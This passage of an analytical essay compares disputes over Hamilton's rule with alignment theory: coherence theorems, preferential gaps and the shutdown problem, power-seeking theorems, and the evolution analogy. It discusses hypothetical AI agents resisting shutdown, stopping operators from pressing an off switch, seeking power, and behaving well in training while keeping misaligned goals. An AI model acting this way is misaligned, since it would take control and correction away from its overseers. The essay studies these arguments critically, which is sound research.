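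Selection reduces the cooperators' share to 48.6%. If each type kept its present average fitness, the population's average would rise by 0.0017, because more animals would belong to the type with more offspring. But with fewer cooperators, both types have fewer cooperating partners. If relatedness stays at 1/4, average fitness falls by about 0.0134. In Fisher's accounting, this fall combines a gain of 0.0017 from selection with a loss of 0.0151 from a worse environment.

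In 1989 the mathematical geneticist Warren Ewens proved that Fisher's theorem, as Price interpreted it, holds for any number of interacting genes and does not require random mating. The counterexamples were still valid, but they concerned the total change in average fitness, which the theorem does not describe.

The theorem's importance remained controversial. Price himself thought it was less important than Fisher had believed. In 2008, Samir Okasha argued that its biological significance depends on whether one accepts Fisher's unusual idea of the environment. In the synergy game, selection itself makes cooperators rarer, so it seems odd to blame the resulting loss on the environment. One can reply that selection directly changes only the frequencies of genes, and that animals then do worse because they have different neighbours. But the theorem does not give the total change, which one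 needs to know whether the population will have more offspring.

Hamilton's rule has reached much the same stage. Biologists accept the regression version as mathematics but disagree about its value. This dispute probably lasted longer for two reasons. Price could work out from Fisher's work the one meaning he intended, whereas Hamilton's 1964 and 1970 papers support different versions of his rule. Biologists also use Hamilton's rule to interpret measurements of real animals, so they have to decide what its costs and benefits mean.

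## Do coherence theorems show that capable AI systems will maximise a utility function?

Alignment theory, which has similar disputes, partly concerns AI systems more capable than any that exist, so its researchers rely on theorems about idealised agents as well as on experiments.

One influential argument starts from the idea that a capable agent will not throw away things it values. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) sets it out roughly as follows. Certain "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility. (One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.) Advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies, so one will be able to represent them this way. Writers often add that such systems would pursue goals in the ordinary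 sense, gather resources and power, and resist shutdown.

The theorems behind this argument are as sound as the algebra of Hamilton's rule. The dispute is over whether any of them supports the argument's first step, and how much the conclusion would rule out if it were true.

### Four axioms and a money pump

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 10, 6 and 0. An even chance of the best and the worst has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility will prefer getting the middle outcome for certain.

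According to the theorem, one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X | Having no ranking at all of two very different careers, not even as equals |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Preferring apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples |
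| Independence | If X is better than Y, a chance p of X (otherwise Z) is better than the same chance of Y (otherwise Z) | Preferring an apple to a banana, but a 10% chance of a banana to a 10% chance of an apple |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse | Refusing to accept any risk of Z, however small, to get X instead of Y |

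The theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if a utility function can represent them. It does not show that an agent that violates an axiom will pursue a dominated strategy or lose anything. Theorists use money pumps to argue that such an agent can lose. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own preferences, even though it knew in advance what trades it would be offered.

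*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a simple money pump for an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The agent starts with A, trades it for C, and then trades C for B. Finally it pays a small sum to trade B for A, which leaves it with what it started with but less money. Gustafsson argues that there are compelling money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but he finds only "almost" a money-pump argument for continuity.

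Money-pump arguments are meant to show that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Thornley points out that alignment theorists need to show instead that advanced AI systems will in fact satisfy them. He adds that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how agents choose.

Thornley also checked the other results that writers have called coherence theorems. Some, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't concern losses. "Dutch book" arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. Under this theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of positive probabilities. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, so it cannot show that an agent must have such preferences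 to avoid dominated strategies.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

Even if AI systems satisfy the axioms, it is unclear how much follows about their behaviour. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of what happens.

One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose that at each of three moments it can either twitch (T) or stay still (S). There are eight possible histories, from TTT to SSS, and this robot always produces TTT. We can define a utility function that gives TTT a value of 1 and the other seven histories 0, and the robot maximises it. If the robot had produced TST instead, we could have given TST the value of 1.

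When chance affects events, the robot may be unable to guarantee any particular history. Shah's construction avoids this problem by giving one point each time the robot takes the action its policy prescribes, given everything that has happened so far. Over ten steps the robot always scores ten, whatever happens by chance, and any other policy could score less. The same construction works for an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A", or one that follows a list of randomly generated actions.

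It works even for the agent that Gustafsson's trader exploited. If that agent assigns 1 to making exactly those three trades and 0 to everything else, it has lost nothing it cares about. An observer can call the trades a mistake only by assuming that the agent cares about the goods and money it ends up with.

Shah's construction is the closest parallel in alignment theory to the regression version of Hamilton's rule. It fits a utility function to reproduce a history, just as the regression fits B and C by least squares to reproduce a change in gene frequency. Both methods always succeed, but they can't predict anything because we have to know what happened before we can do the calculation. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise notes that any observed behaviour is consistent with a utility function that ranks it above every alternative.

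To make predictions, a theorist must restrict the utility function. John Wentworth and David Lorell do this in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, where value depends only on the state of the world at a final time. Suppose a robot can reach either the kitchen or the garage from both the hall and the yard. It goes to the kitchen from the hall, but to the garage from the yard. If only the final room matters, both choices can be optimal only if the two rooms are equally valuable. If we assume that they are not, the robot is not maximising a utility function of this kind.

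The restricted claim can therefore be wrong, much as the payoff version of Hamilton's rule can be wrong because it fixes b and c in advance. Restricting the claim also means assuming that an AI system's utility function will depend only on states of the world, which Shah sees no reason to take for granted.

The parallel with Hamilton's rule fails in two ways. The regression version reduces a whole population to a few numbers, which usually have unique values and divide selection into parts that biologists may find informative. The twitching robot's utility function needs a value for every possible history and only repeats the record of what the robot did, and countless other functions would fit that record equally well.

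The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also differs from Shah's construction because it has four conditions, any of which an agent with definite preferences between specified lotteries can violate. The regression version, by contrast, imposes no condition on how behaviour affects fitness. The looser claim that an agent's behaviour maximises some utility function over histories is true whatever the agent does. Predicting from that claim that the agent will have dangerous goals requires a further assumption about what it values.

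Shah accepted that nobody would build a twitching robot on purpose. He also expected an agent with an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple. But these are arguments about what people build, and they don't follow from the theorem.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still pushes systems towards consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. Training could be one source of this push, because a system scored on its results will get lower scores if it wastes effort going in circles. This is a good reason to expect some goal-directed behaviour from systems trained on results, though its strength depends on what developers score.

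### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. It may be indifferent, as most people would be between two pots of ten dollars, and then adding a dollar to either pot would settle the choice. Or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar.

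Completeness allows indifference but rules out gaps in preference. Suppose a person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. A utility function would have to give the album the same value as each of the other two options. Those two would then have the same value, which contradicts the person's preference for the egg with the dollar.

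An agent that always has to choose something can still have incomplete preferences, because it can choose arbitrarily between two options without being indifferent between them. To find out whether it is indifferent, we have to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes.

In the money pump against gaps, which Thornley takes from Gustafsson and the philosopher Ruth Chang, the agent has A and can swap it for B. If it does, it can then swap B for A-minus. The agent knows about both offers from the start.

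| First offer (A for B) | Second offer (B for A-minus) | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Does not arise | A |
| Accepts | Refuses | B |
| Accepts | Accepts | A-minus |

The agent has no preference that rules out either swap. If it tosses a coin each time, it will end up with A-minus a quarter of the time, leaving it a dollar worse off than if it had kept A.

However, the agent's preferences never force it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. Once it has swapped A for B, the agent must refuse A-minus and keep B. If it still tosses a coin for the first offer, it ends up with A or B with equal probability. This policy does not require it to act against its preferences, because it does not prefer A-minus to B.

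Thornley proves that this is true more generally if the agent knows the available trades, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Such an agent gives up A only if at least one option it will reach is not worse than A. Suppose the policy forced it to take C when it would rather have B. The policy must have ruled out B for being worse than A, and C is worse than B, so C is also worse than A. Every option would then be worse than A, and the agent would not have given up A.

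The policy makes an agent's choices depend on its past. It lets an agent that was given B swap it for A-minus, but forbids the swap if the agent gave up A to get B. Some philosophers find this irrational, since A is no longer available in either case, and Gustafsson's book includes a chapter against "resolute choice", or sticking to an earlier plan. This objection matters less for alignment theory, because the coherence argument is about what AI systems will do, and an AI system could follow the policy even if it were irrational.

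If the money pump for completeness fails, the case for the other axioms also weakens. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. He suspects that earlier, less careful versions also fail without completeness.

Like the dispute over Hamilton's rule, this one is partly about a name. Wentworth and Lorell use "coherence theorem" for a result about agents that value only final states, and that result can be a valid theorem. Thornley's title denies only that any theorem links avoiding dominated strategies to expected utility without further assumptions, and he seems to be right about that narrower claim.

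### Would a capable agent close the gaps?

Thornley is interested in gaps partly because they might help with the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful agent that people can always switch off. Suppose an agent with complete preferences assigns a value of 10 to continuing its work and 4 to being switched off. It will give up any amount of value below 6 to stop someone from pressing the button. If it instead has a large enough gap between the two outcomes, it has no preference that would lead it to make that sacrifice.

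*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions that Thornley used in 2024 to show how hard the problem is. They include transitivity, a weakened form of independence, and preferences that do not depend on which options are available. Under these assumptions, an agent that thinks it can do more good by continuing to run will prevent its shutdown.

Petersen (2023) reports in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that Wentworth and Lorell objected to using gaps in this way, arguing that preferential gaps make agents play strictly dominated strategies. If so, a capable agent would have a reason to complete its preferences. An invented example shows why this is plausible. The agent with gaps is a committee of two people, which has a preference only when both members agree. It will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. Accepting offer X is worth 3 to the first member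 and −1 to the second. Accepting offer Y is worth −1 to the first and 3 to the second. The committee has no preference between accepting and refusing either offer by itself, but it can also compare plans made in advance.

| Plan | Expected value for first member | Expected value for second member |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse either offer | 0 | 0 |
| Accept X, refuse Y | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Refuse X, accept Y | −0.5 | 1.5 |
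| Accept either offer | 1 | 1 |

Both members prefer accepting both offers to refusing both, so an agent that always refused when it had no preference would get a result that both members consider worse. Planning ahead rules out that plan, but the members still disagree about which of the other three is best, so the agent's preferences remain incomplete.

Petersen generalises this. Under his proposed rule, an agent may choose any plan still open to it unless another plan, available now or earlier, strictly dominates it. He proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, so gaps in its preferences alone do not make an agent exploitable.

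He also asks whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, a process he calls trammelling. The answer depends partly on what the agent knows. Suppose it swaps the egg and dollar for the album, and only then discovers that it could swap the album for the egg alone. The rule makes it refuse, although it has no preference between the two, so it acts as if the rule had filled a gap in its preferences. Petersen proves limits on trammelling when the agent discovers new choices in a setting without chance. If the choices lead only to options it already knew about, no gaps are filled. If they lead to new options, some gaps may be filled, but others always remain.

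Wentworth objected in a comment that this solves the problem only by definition. In his view, an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences. Petersen had compared such an agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this does no harm because the mule chose arbitrarily. Wentworth worries that an agent might arbitrarily choose a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then actively stop its operators from pressing it.

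This objection is a serious problem for the shutdown proposal. A preferential gap allows an agent to leave the button alone but does not require it to, so the proposal needs further conditions on how the agent chooses. But the objection does not make the coherence argument sound, because Petersen's proofs still show that an agent can have incomplete preferences and avoid dominated strategies. He and Wentworth disagree mainly about whether only the agent's actions matter, or also which plans were acceptable at the start.

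Whether real systems will have gaps also depends on how developers train them. In 2025 Thornley and his co-authors tried to train simple agents to have incomplete preferences using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for its behaviour. They gave the agents a lower reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time, and found that the method worked well in that setting. Designers may therefore be able to influence whether a capable system has complete preferences.

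### How consistent are language models?

Researchers have begun to measure how far language models satisfy the axioms. They usually ask a model to choose between two options at a time and check whether its answers fit a single ranking. If a model answered at random, its choices among any three options would form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

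*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured cycles in 20 models, following a method from Mazeika and colleagues (2025). When the models chose between questions from Quora, the more capable ones produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. The more capable models also had stronger preferences, meaning their choices were further from an even split.

Some of the trend may arise because weaker models often favour whichever option appears in a particular position, which can create cycles even if the model barely compares the options. Without the most biased models, the Quora correlation was −0.60 across 14 models, but a correlation based only on their rank order was weaker, at −0.43, and could easily have been due to chance. For choices between work tasks from a benchmark called GDPval, the correlation across the remaining 13 models was only −0.25. *AI Revealed Preferences* treats the full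 set as more representative, because the biased models "are incoherent either way". That is reasonable for measuring consistency, but less so for showing that capable models have more orderly values, since some of them may only have stopped favouring one position.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model ranks seven moral principles consistently, which a model could easily fail to do. For each of the 21 pairs of principles, it asks the model which violation is worse. There are more than two million possible patterns of answers, and only 5,040 of them, about one in 400, fit a single ranking. Because models do not always give the same answer, the test has a looser standard, which requires a model to agree with the ranking at least half the time on each pair, and a stricter one, which requires at least 90%. The claim that a model ranks these principles consistently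 can therefore be false, unlike the claim that a robot maximises some utility function over histories.

Completeness is harder to test, because a model that must pick one of two options will always appear to prefer one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures "completeness" as the probability that a model chooses one of the options offered. A model could get a perfect score and still have preferential gaps. The measure is useful for checking whether a model follows instructions, but it doesn't test the theorem's completeness axiom.

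Fitting a utility function to the answers can hide gaps altogether. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a method that uses 12,500 comparisons among 500 items. It gives each item x an average utility μ(x), and assumes that the item's utility varies randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √2)

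where Φ converts a difference in utility into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 92%.

Suppose that a language model chooses A over A-minus 92% of the time, but splits its choices evenly between A and B and between B and A-minus. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting utilities imply that it chooses A over A-minus 78% of the time, A over B 65% of the time and B over A-minus 65% of the time. They understate its preference for A over A-minus and imply two preferences that it doesn't have. This is misspecification, the same problem van Veelen found when biologists fit a formula without a synergy term.

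A researcher who looked at the three percentages separately would notice the mismatch, but it would not prove that the model had a gap in its preferences. The model might have a complete ranking each time but value the egg more on some occasions than on others. It would then almost always take the extra dollar while splitting its choices between the egg and the album. Researchers would need to know more about how the model's choices vary to tell the two explanations apart.

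Independence and continuity concern lotteries, so comparisons between guaranteed outcomes cannot test them. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) evaluates reasoning models against all four of the theorem's axioms.

These measurements test whether particular models satisfy the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for particular choices. They cannot confirm or refute the theorem itself, which holds whether or not any AI system satisfies its conditions. More capable models have fewer preference cycles, which is some evidence that capability and transitivity go together. This does not show that the models became consistent in order to avoid exploitation, since training them to give better answers could also make them more consistent.

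A model could also rank Quora questions with perfect consistency and have no goals beyond answering them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suggests that it is sometimes more important to work out what goals, if any, an advanced AI system is likely to develop than to have a formal model of how it makes decisions.

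## What do the theorems on power-seeking show about trained AI systems?

Nobody can reliably predict what goals an advanced AI system will develop, so some researchers have looked for behaviour that would serve almost any goal. A system cannot fetch coffee or prove theorems after someone switches it off, and more computing power might help with either task. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many kinds of intelligent agent would therefore probably pursue survival and resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

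*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea a mathematical form by proving that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. As with the coherence theorems, the main objection is that trained systems may not resemble the agents the proof describes.

### One final state or three

The theorem concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state. Under an optimal policy, the agent collects as much reward as possible over time.

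Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, it enters room A and can never leave. If it goes right, it enters a hall and then chooses room B, C or D, where it also stays permanently. The robot will spend nearly all its time in its final room, so if it gives enough weight to future reward, its optimal policy is to go to the room with the highest reward.

Suppose the rewards for the four rooms are 10, 6, 3 and 0, in any order. There are 24 ways to assign them. Room A gets the 10 in six of these, so going left is optimal in six assignments and going right, toward the other three rooms, is optimal in 18. The split is the same for any four different numbers. If room A represents shutdown, avoiding shutdown is optimal in three quarters of the assignments.

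Each reassignment of the same numbers is a permutation. Turner and colleagues compare their definition of "most" to a vote among the permutations of a reward function. The larger branch must get at least as many votes as the smaller one, whatever reward function we start with. Their general theorem covers loops and other long-run patterns of movement as well as single rooms. Roughly, if the patterns on one branch include a relabelled copy of those on another, and the branches are separate enough, the first branch gets at least as many votes as the second.

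They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The discount factor γ is how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. R(s) is the reward for state s, and V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect from s onwards. The average is over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction converts the total to a per-step value.

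If each room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, room A has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such reward. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average value of the largest of three such rewards. An agent that goes right therefore seeks power in this sense.

Power and optimal behaviour are not linked by definition. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is optimal twice as often, because the state with more power is a detour for most reward functions.

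### What the proof assumes

| Assumption | In the robot example | Why a trained system may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies | The robot always reaches the best room | Training rarely finds the best possible policy |
| Every permutation counts equally | Room A is as likely as any other to have the highest reward | Developers choose the rewards, and training shapes the goals |
| A known, finite environment | There are four final rooms | A real system sees only part of the world, which has no agreed list of states |

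Defenders of the regression version of Hamilton's rule argued that the rule did not need additivity. By contrast, nobody claims that the power-seeking theorem holds without any assumptions, and the paper states them openly. People disagree about whether trained systems satisfy these assumptions, which is partly an empirical question.

Turner and colleagues cautioned that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power. But they conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The theorem does not establish this conjecture, since the robot can go right without taking anything from anyone.

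### Agents that do not act optimally

The first assumption researchers tried to remove was that agents act optimally. This assumption can give odd results even for people. For example, some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, so an optimal version of you has the power to win the lottery.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making method is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect its choices. In the robot example, six assignments give room A the 10. In each of them, swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D produces an assignment that sends the robot right. These 18 swaps all produce different assignments, so at least three times as many assignments favour the right as the left. The same count applies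 to any decision-making method that responds to the swaps in this way, even one that is far from optimal.

The result also covers a robot that picks its final room at random. It goes right three times in four whatever the rewards are, but it isn't pursuing anything. The theorem's "tendency to seek power" can therefore come from the number of options alone.

Some learning methods fail the condition because they are too weak. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a method called DQN explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, so no change to the rewards in other rooms can get it to go there. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, since developers want methods that can train a system for many tasks. They predict that sufficiently advanced training will produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function.

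The first part of this argument is plausible, but the prediction is about all possible settings, and developers use only a few. Similarly, a taxi can go to any address in a city, but we cannot work out where passengers ask to go by counting the addresses in each district.

Turner later decided that optimal policies were the wrong place to start. A critic had told him that the optimal design for human reproduction would probably have us born with vast knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner disagreed at the time and has since called this a serious error. He still thinks the 2022 result is informative about the default incentives of systems that choose actions by their outcomes.

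### Counting the ways to be switched off

The robot's preference for the right depends on counting shutdown as a single state. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing that state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states. An agent can move around Dreamland but never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

Suppose Dreamland, which has ten rooms, replaces room A. Ten of the 13 final rooms are now in Dreamland, so the best room is there 77% of the time. By the same count as before, most reward functions now favour going left.

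Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If such counts are a good guide to real systems, developers could remove the danger by offering them Dreamland. If a capable system would instead notice that all the rooms in Dreamland are much alike, then neither the number of rooms nor the fact that shutdown is a single state helps much in predicting what it will choose.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives one good reply that does not depend on counting states. Tarsney compares everything an agent could bring about in two situations, including the probabilities of different outcomes. An agent that stays on can do nothing, which would have much the same results as shutdown, or it can do other things. Its options therefore include the one that shutdown offers. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose a situation that offers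 every option the alternative does and some others.

This reply assumes that the agent does not care whether it is switched off or idle. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks that models of real decisions should allow for agents that do care. An agent might care how an outcome comes about as well as what the outcome is. If being off and being idle count as different outcomes, the agent can no longer get everything that shutdown offers by staying on. Tarsney's argument is still the better basis for expecting systems to avoid shutdown, because most goals that people give an AI system concern results in the world, and the difference between being off and being idle hardly matters for those goals.

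### Are learned goals anything like random ones?

Suppose training usually works, so that nine times out of ten the robot learns a goal that gives room A the highest reward. The robot will then go left 90% of the time. The theorem would still be true, because it counts permutations regardless of how often training produces each one. Turner and colleagues made this point themselves, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

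Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to take training into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. A goal is compatible with training if the agent's behaviour during training was optimal for it. Many goals can meet this condition. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible.

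They then suppose that the agent enters a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on, and cannot return to any state it saw in training. Its behaviour in training gives no information about the rewards its goal assigns to the new states, so we can permute those rewards and still have a goal compatible with that behaviour. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. If there are n such states and the agent cares enough about the future, at least n out of every n + 1 compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% when n is nine.

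To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a compatible goal at random and that rewards are never negative. If rewards can be negative, the result can reverse, because an agent that would receive only negative rewards does best to shut down and receive just one.

CoinRun itself gives a reason to doubt the assumption that values for new states are chosen at random. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned the wrong goal, but it was following a simple pattern from training, which random values would not have produced. Krakovna and Kramar do show that good behaviour in training does not determine later behaviour. How likely a system is to avoid shutdown depends on how training generalises, which they leave to future work.

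Thorstad objects more broadly to counting permutations of an agent's values. He argues that an agent acts on the values it actually has, and that the permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a possible set of values, but he was never likely to acquire it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to become a criminal.

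Those most worried about power-seeking have an answer that does not assume random goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with far-reaching misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, so training would reinforce the misaligned goals behind it. If this is right, moral understanding and a good training record offer less reassurance than Thorstad suggests. But the argument assumes the system already has such goals, and the theorems do not show how likely that is.

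*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) predicts that capable planning systems with problematic objectives will have incentives to seek power by default. But it also describes a serious possibility that developers will find it fairly easy to train systems not to seek power. Theorems about permutations can't settle how easy this will be, because that depends on what training does.

Turner criticises his first paper for treating the reward function as if it were the trained agent's goal. In practice, training uses rewards to adjust a network's parameters. Turner and Tadepalli note that this affects how the system behaves in new situations but does not ensure that it will try to maximise reward there. Turner thinks their 2022 paper makes the same mistake to a lesser degree.

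His view of what follows from the theorems has also changed. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the first paper to argue that maximising an objective was an "unnatural or improper frame" for designing safe AI. He now sees no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity without someone directing them towards a large-scale task, but he worries about people turning models into agents and giving them such tasks.

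Turner's essay *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong* also criticizes an argument based on counting the functions a network could learn. A commenter replied that people known for counting arguments do not generally endorse this version. That is a fair point about those people, but anyone who makes such an argument still has to explain why training would make the possibilities they count about equally likely.

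### From wanting power to taking it

Even if goals were random, an agent might not seek much power. Bostrom goes from claiming that something would be useful to claiming that agents will pursue it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

The theorems show that larger sets of options are often better to have, but they don't show what an agent would have to risk or give up to get them. Suppose an agent values its present prospects at 0.6, gaining more power at 0.9, and trying but failing at 0. It should try only if its chance of success is above two thirds.

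Gallow examined what an agent would choose if its desires were random. In a one-off decision between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the robot example, where the robot is as likely to prefer room A to room B as the reverse, but three of its four possible destinations are on the right. Gallow likewise finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, as well as biases towards preserving one's desires and leaving less to chance.

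He does not find a general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. For example, a novel and disruptive agent might leave less to chance by ending its life than by preserving it. The biases can also be small. In his example with three acts, the agent has a 38% probability of choosing the act that leaves least to chance and a 29% probability of choosing the one that leaves most.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence, but he proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two agents that assign utility 1 to the outcomes they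 want and 0 to the others.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with any of three outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent would rather rule out the worst outcome, and the second would rather make the best one more likely. To predict which option an agent will choose, we need to know something about its goals.

The prediction is stronger if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such power would be attractive whatever the agent's goals are, unless its prospects were already very good or it had to give up a great deal in the attempt. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry. He is right that a danger can be serious without being probable.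 But he does not argue that the goals of real systems will be anything like random, so his theorems do not establish that 50% chance.

Thorstad asks how much power an agent would seek. He says that he wants to be paid every month but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe must show that AI systems would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly observe that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors.

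Power in the theorems also need not be power over anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all of whom would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. But he notes that when agents want different things and will not give way, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of another's. A system that aims to keep running when people want to switch it off is in this position. The theorems therefore give more reason to expect a system to resist shutdown than to expect it to take over the world.

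### What the behaviour of current models adds

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it said that it would not and that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. He takes this as evidence that such systems understand human instructions too well to pursue them in the disastrous ways that critics imagine.

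The answer shows that the model recognised the moral problem, but it is weaker evidence of what a system would do, since an agent with bad goals might give the same answer. By 2026, developers were using language models as agents on long tasks, so researchers could observe their actions as well as their answers. If an agent repeatedly disabled its off switch during tests, that would be a good reason to worry about that agent, and consistent compliance would be somewhat reassuring.

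Neither result would confirm or refute the theorem. In the robot example, six of the 24 assignments send the robot to room A, so a system that accepts shutdown is consistent with the count. A system that resists might have learned to resist from its training text, or it might have prioritized finishing its task.

Observations can instead test whether the theorem applies. To find out whether a training method is retargetable, researchers could train a robot on each of the 24 assignments and count how many go right. This would test how the method responds to rewards, but not whether developers are equally likely to choose each assignment. To test that, researchers would have to study the goals that systems acquire from the training developers actually use.

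## Does the comparison between evolution and AI training rest on a disputed result?

Another argument about the goals of AI systems compares training to the natural selection that produced the human brain. Evolution selected humans for inclusive fitness, yet people use contraception and eat food that makes them ill. By analogy, training an AI system on an objective may produce a system that pursues something else. Biologists disagree about what inclusive fitness is and whether selection maximises it. Their dispute barely affects the modest form of the argument, but it weakens some stronger versions.

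### From apes to AI systems

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument a technical vocabulary. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that score well on the developers' "base objective". The network it finds may also be an optimiser, with its own "mesa-objective". The two objectives can differ without anyone noticing during training, as with the CoinRun agent that learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

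Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate this. They write that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness. Plants just follow inherited rules, but human brains search for ways to reach goals, and those goals rarely include making one's genes more common. In a footnote they call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

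The AI safety researcher Nate Soares relies more on the comparison in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities start to work far outside its training but its good behaviour does not, and evolution is his central analogy for this. Apes could not reason about fitness, so they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Their human descendants became able to reason about fitness, but they kept the old motives and invented condoms. Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable pulls a system's aims towards what its developers want.

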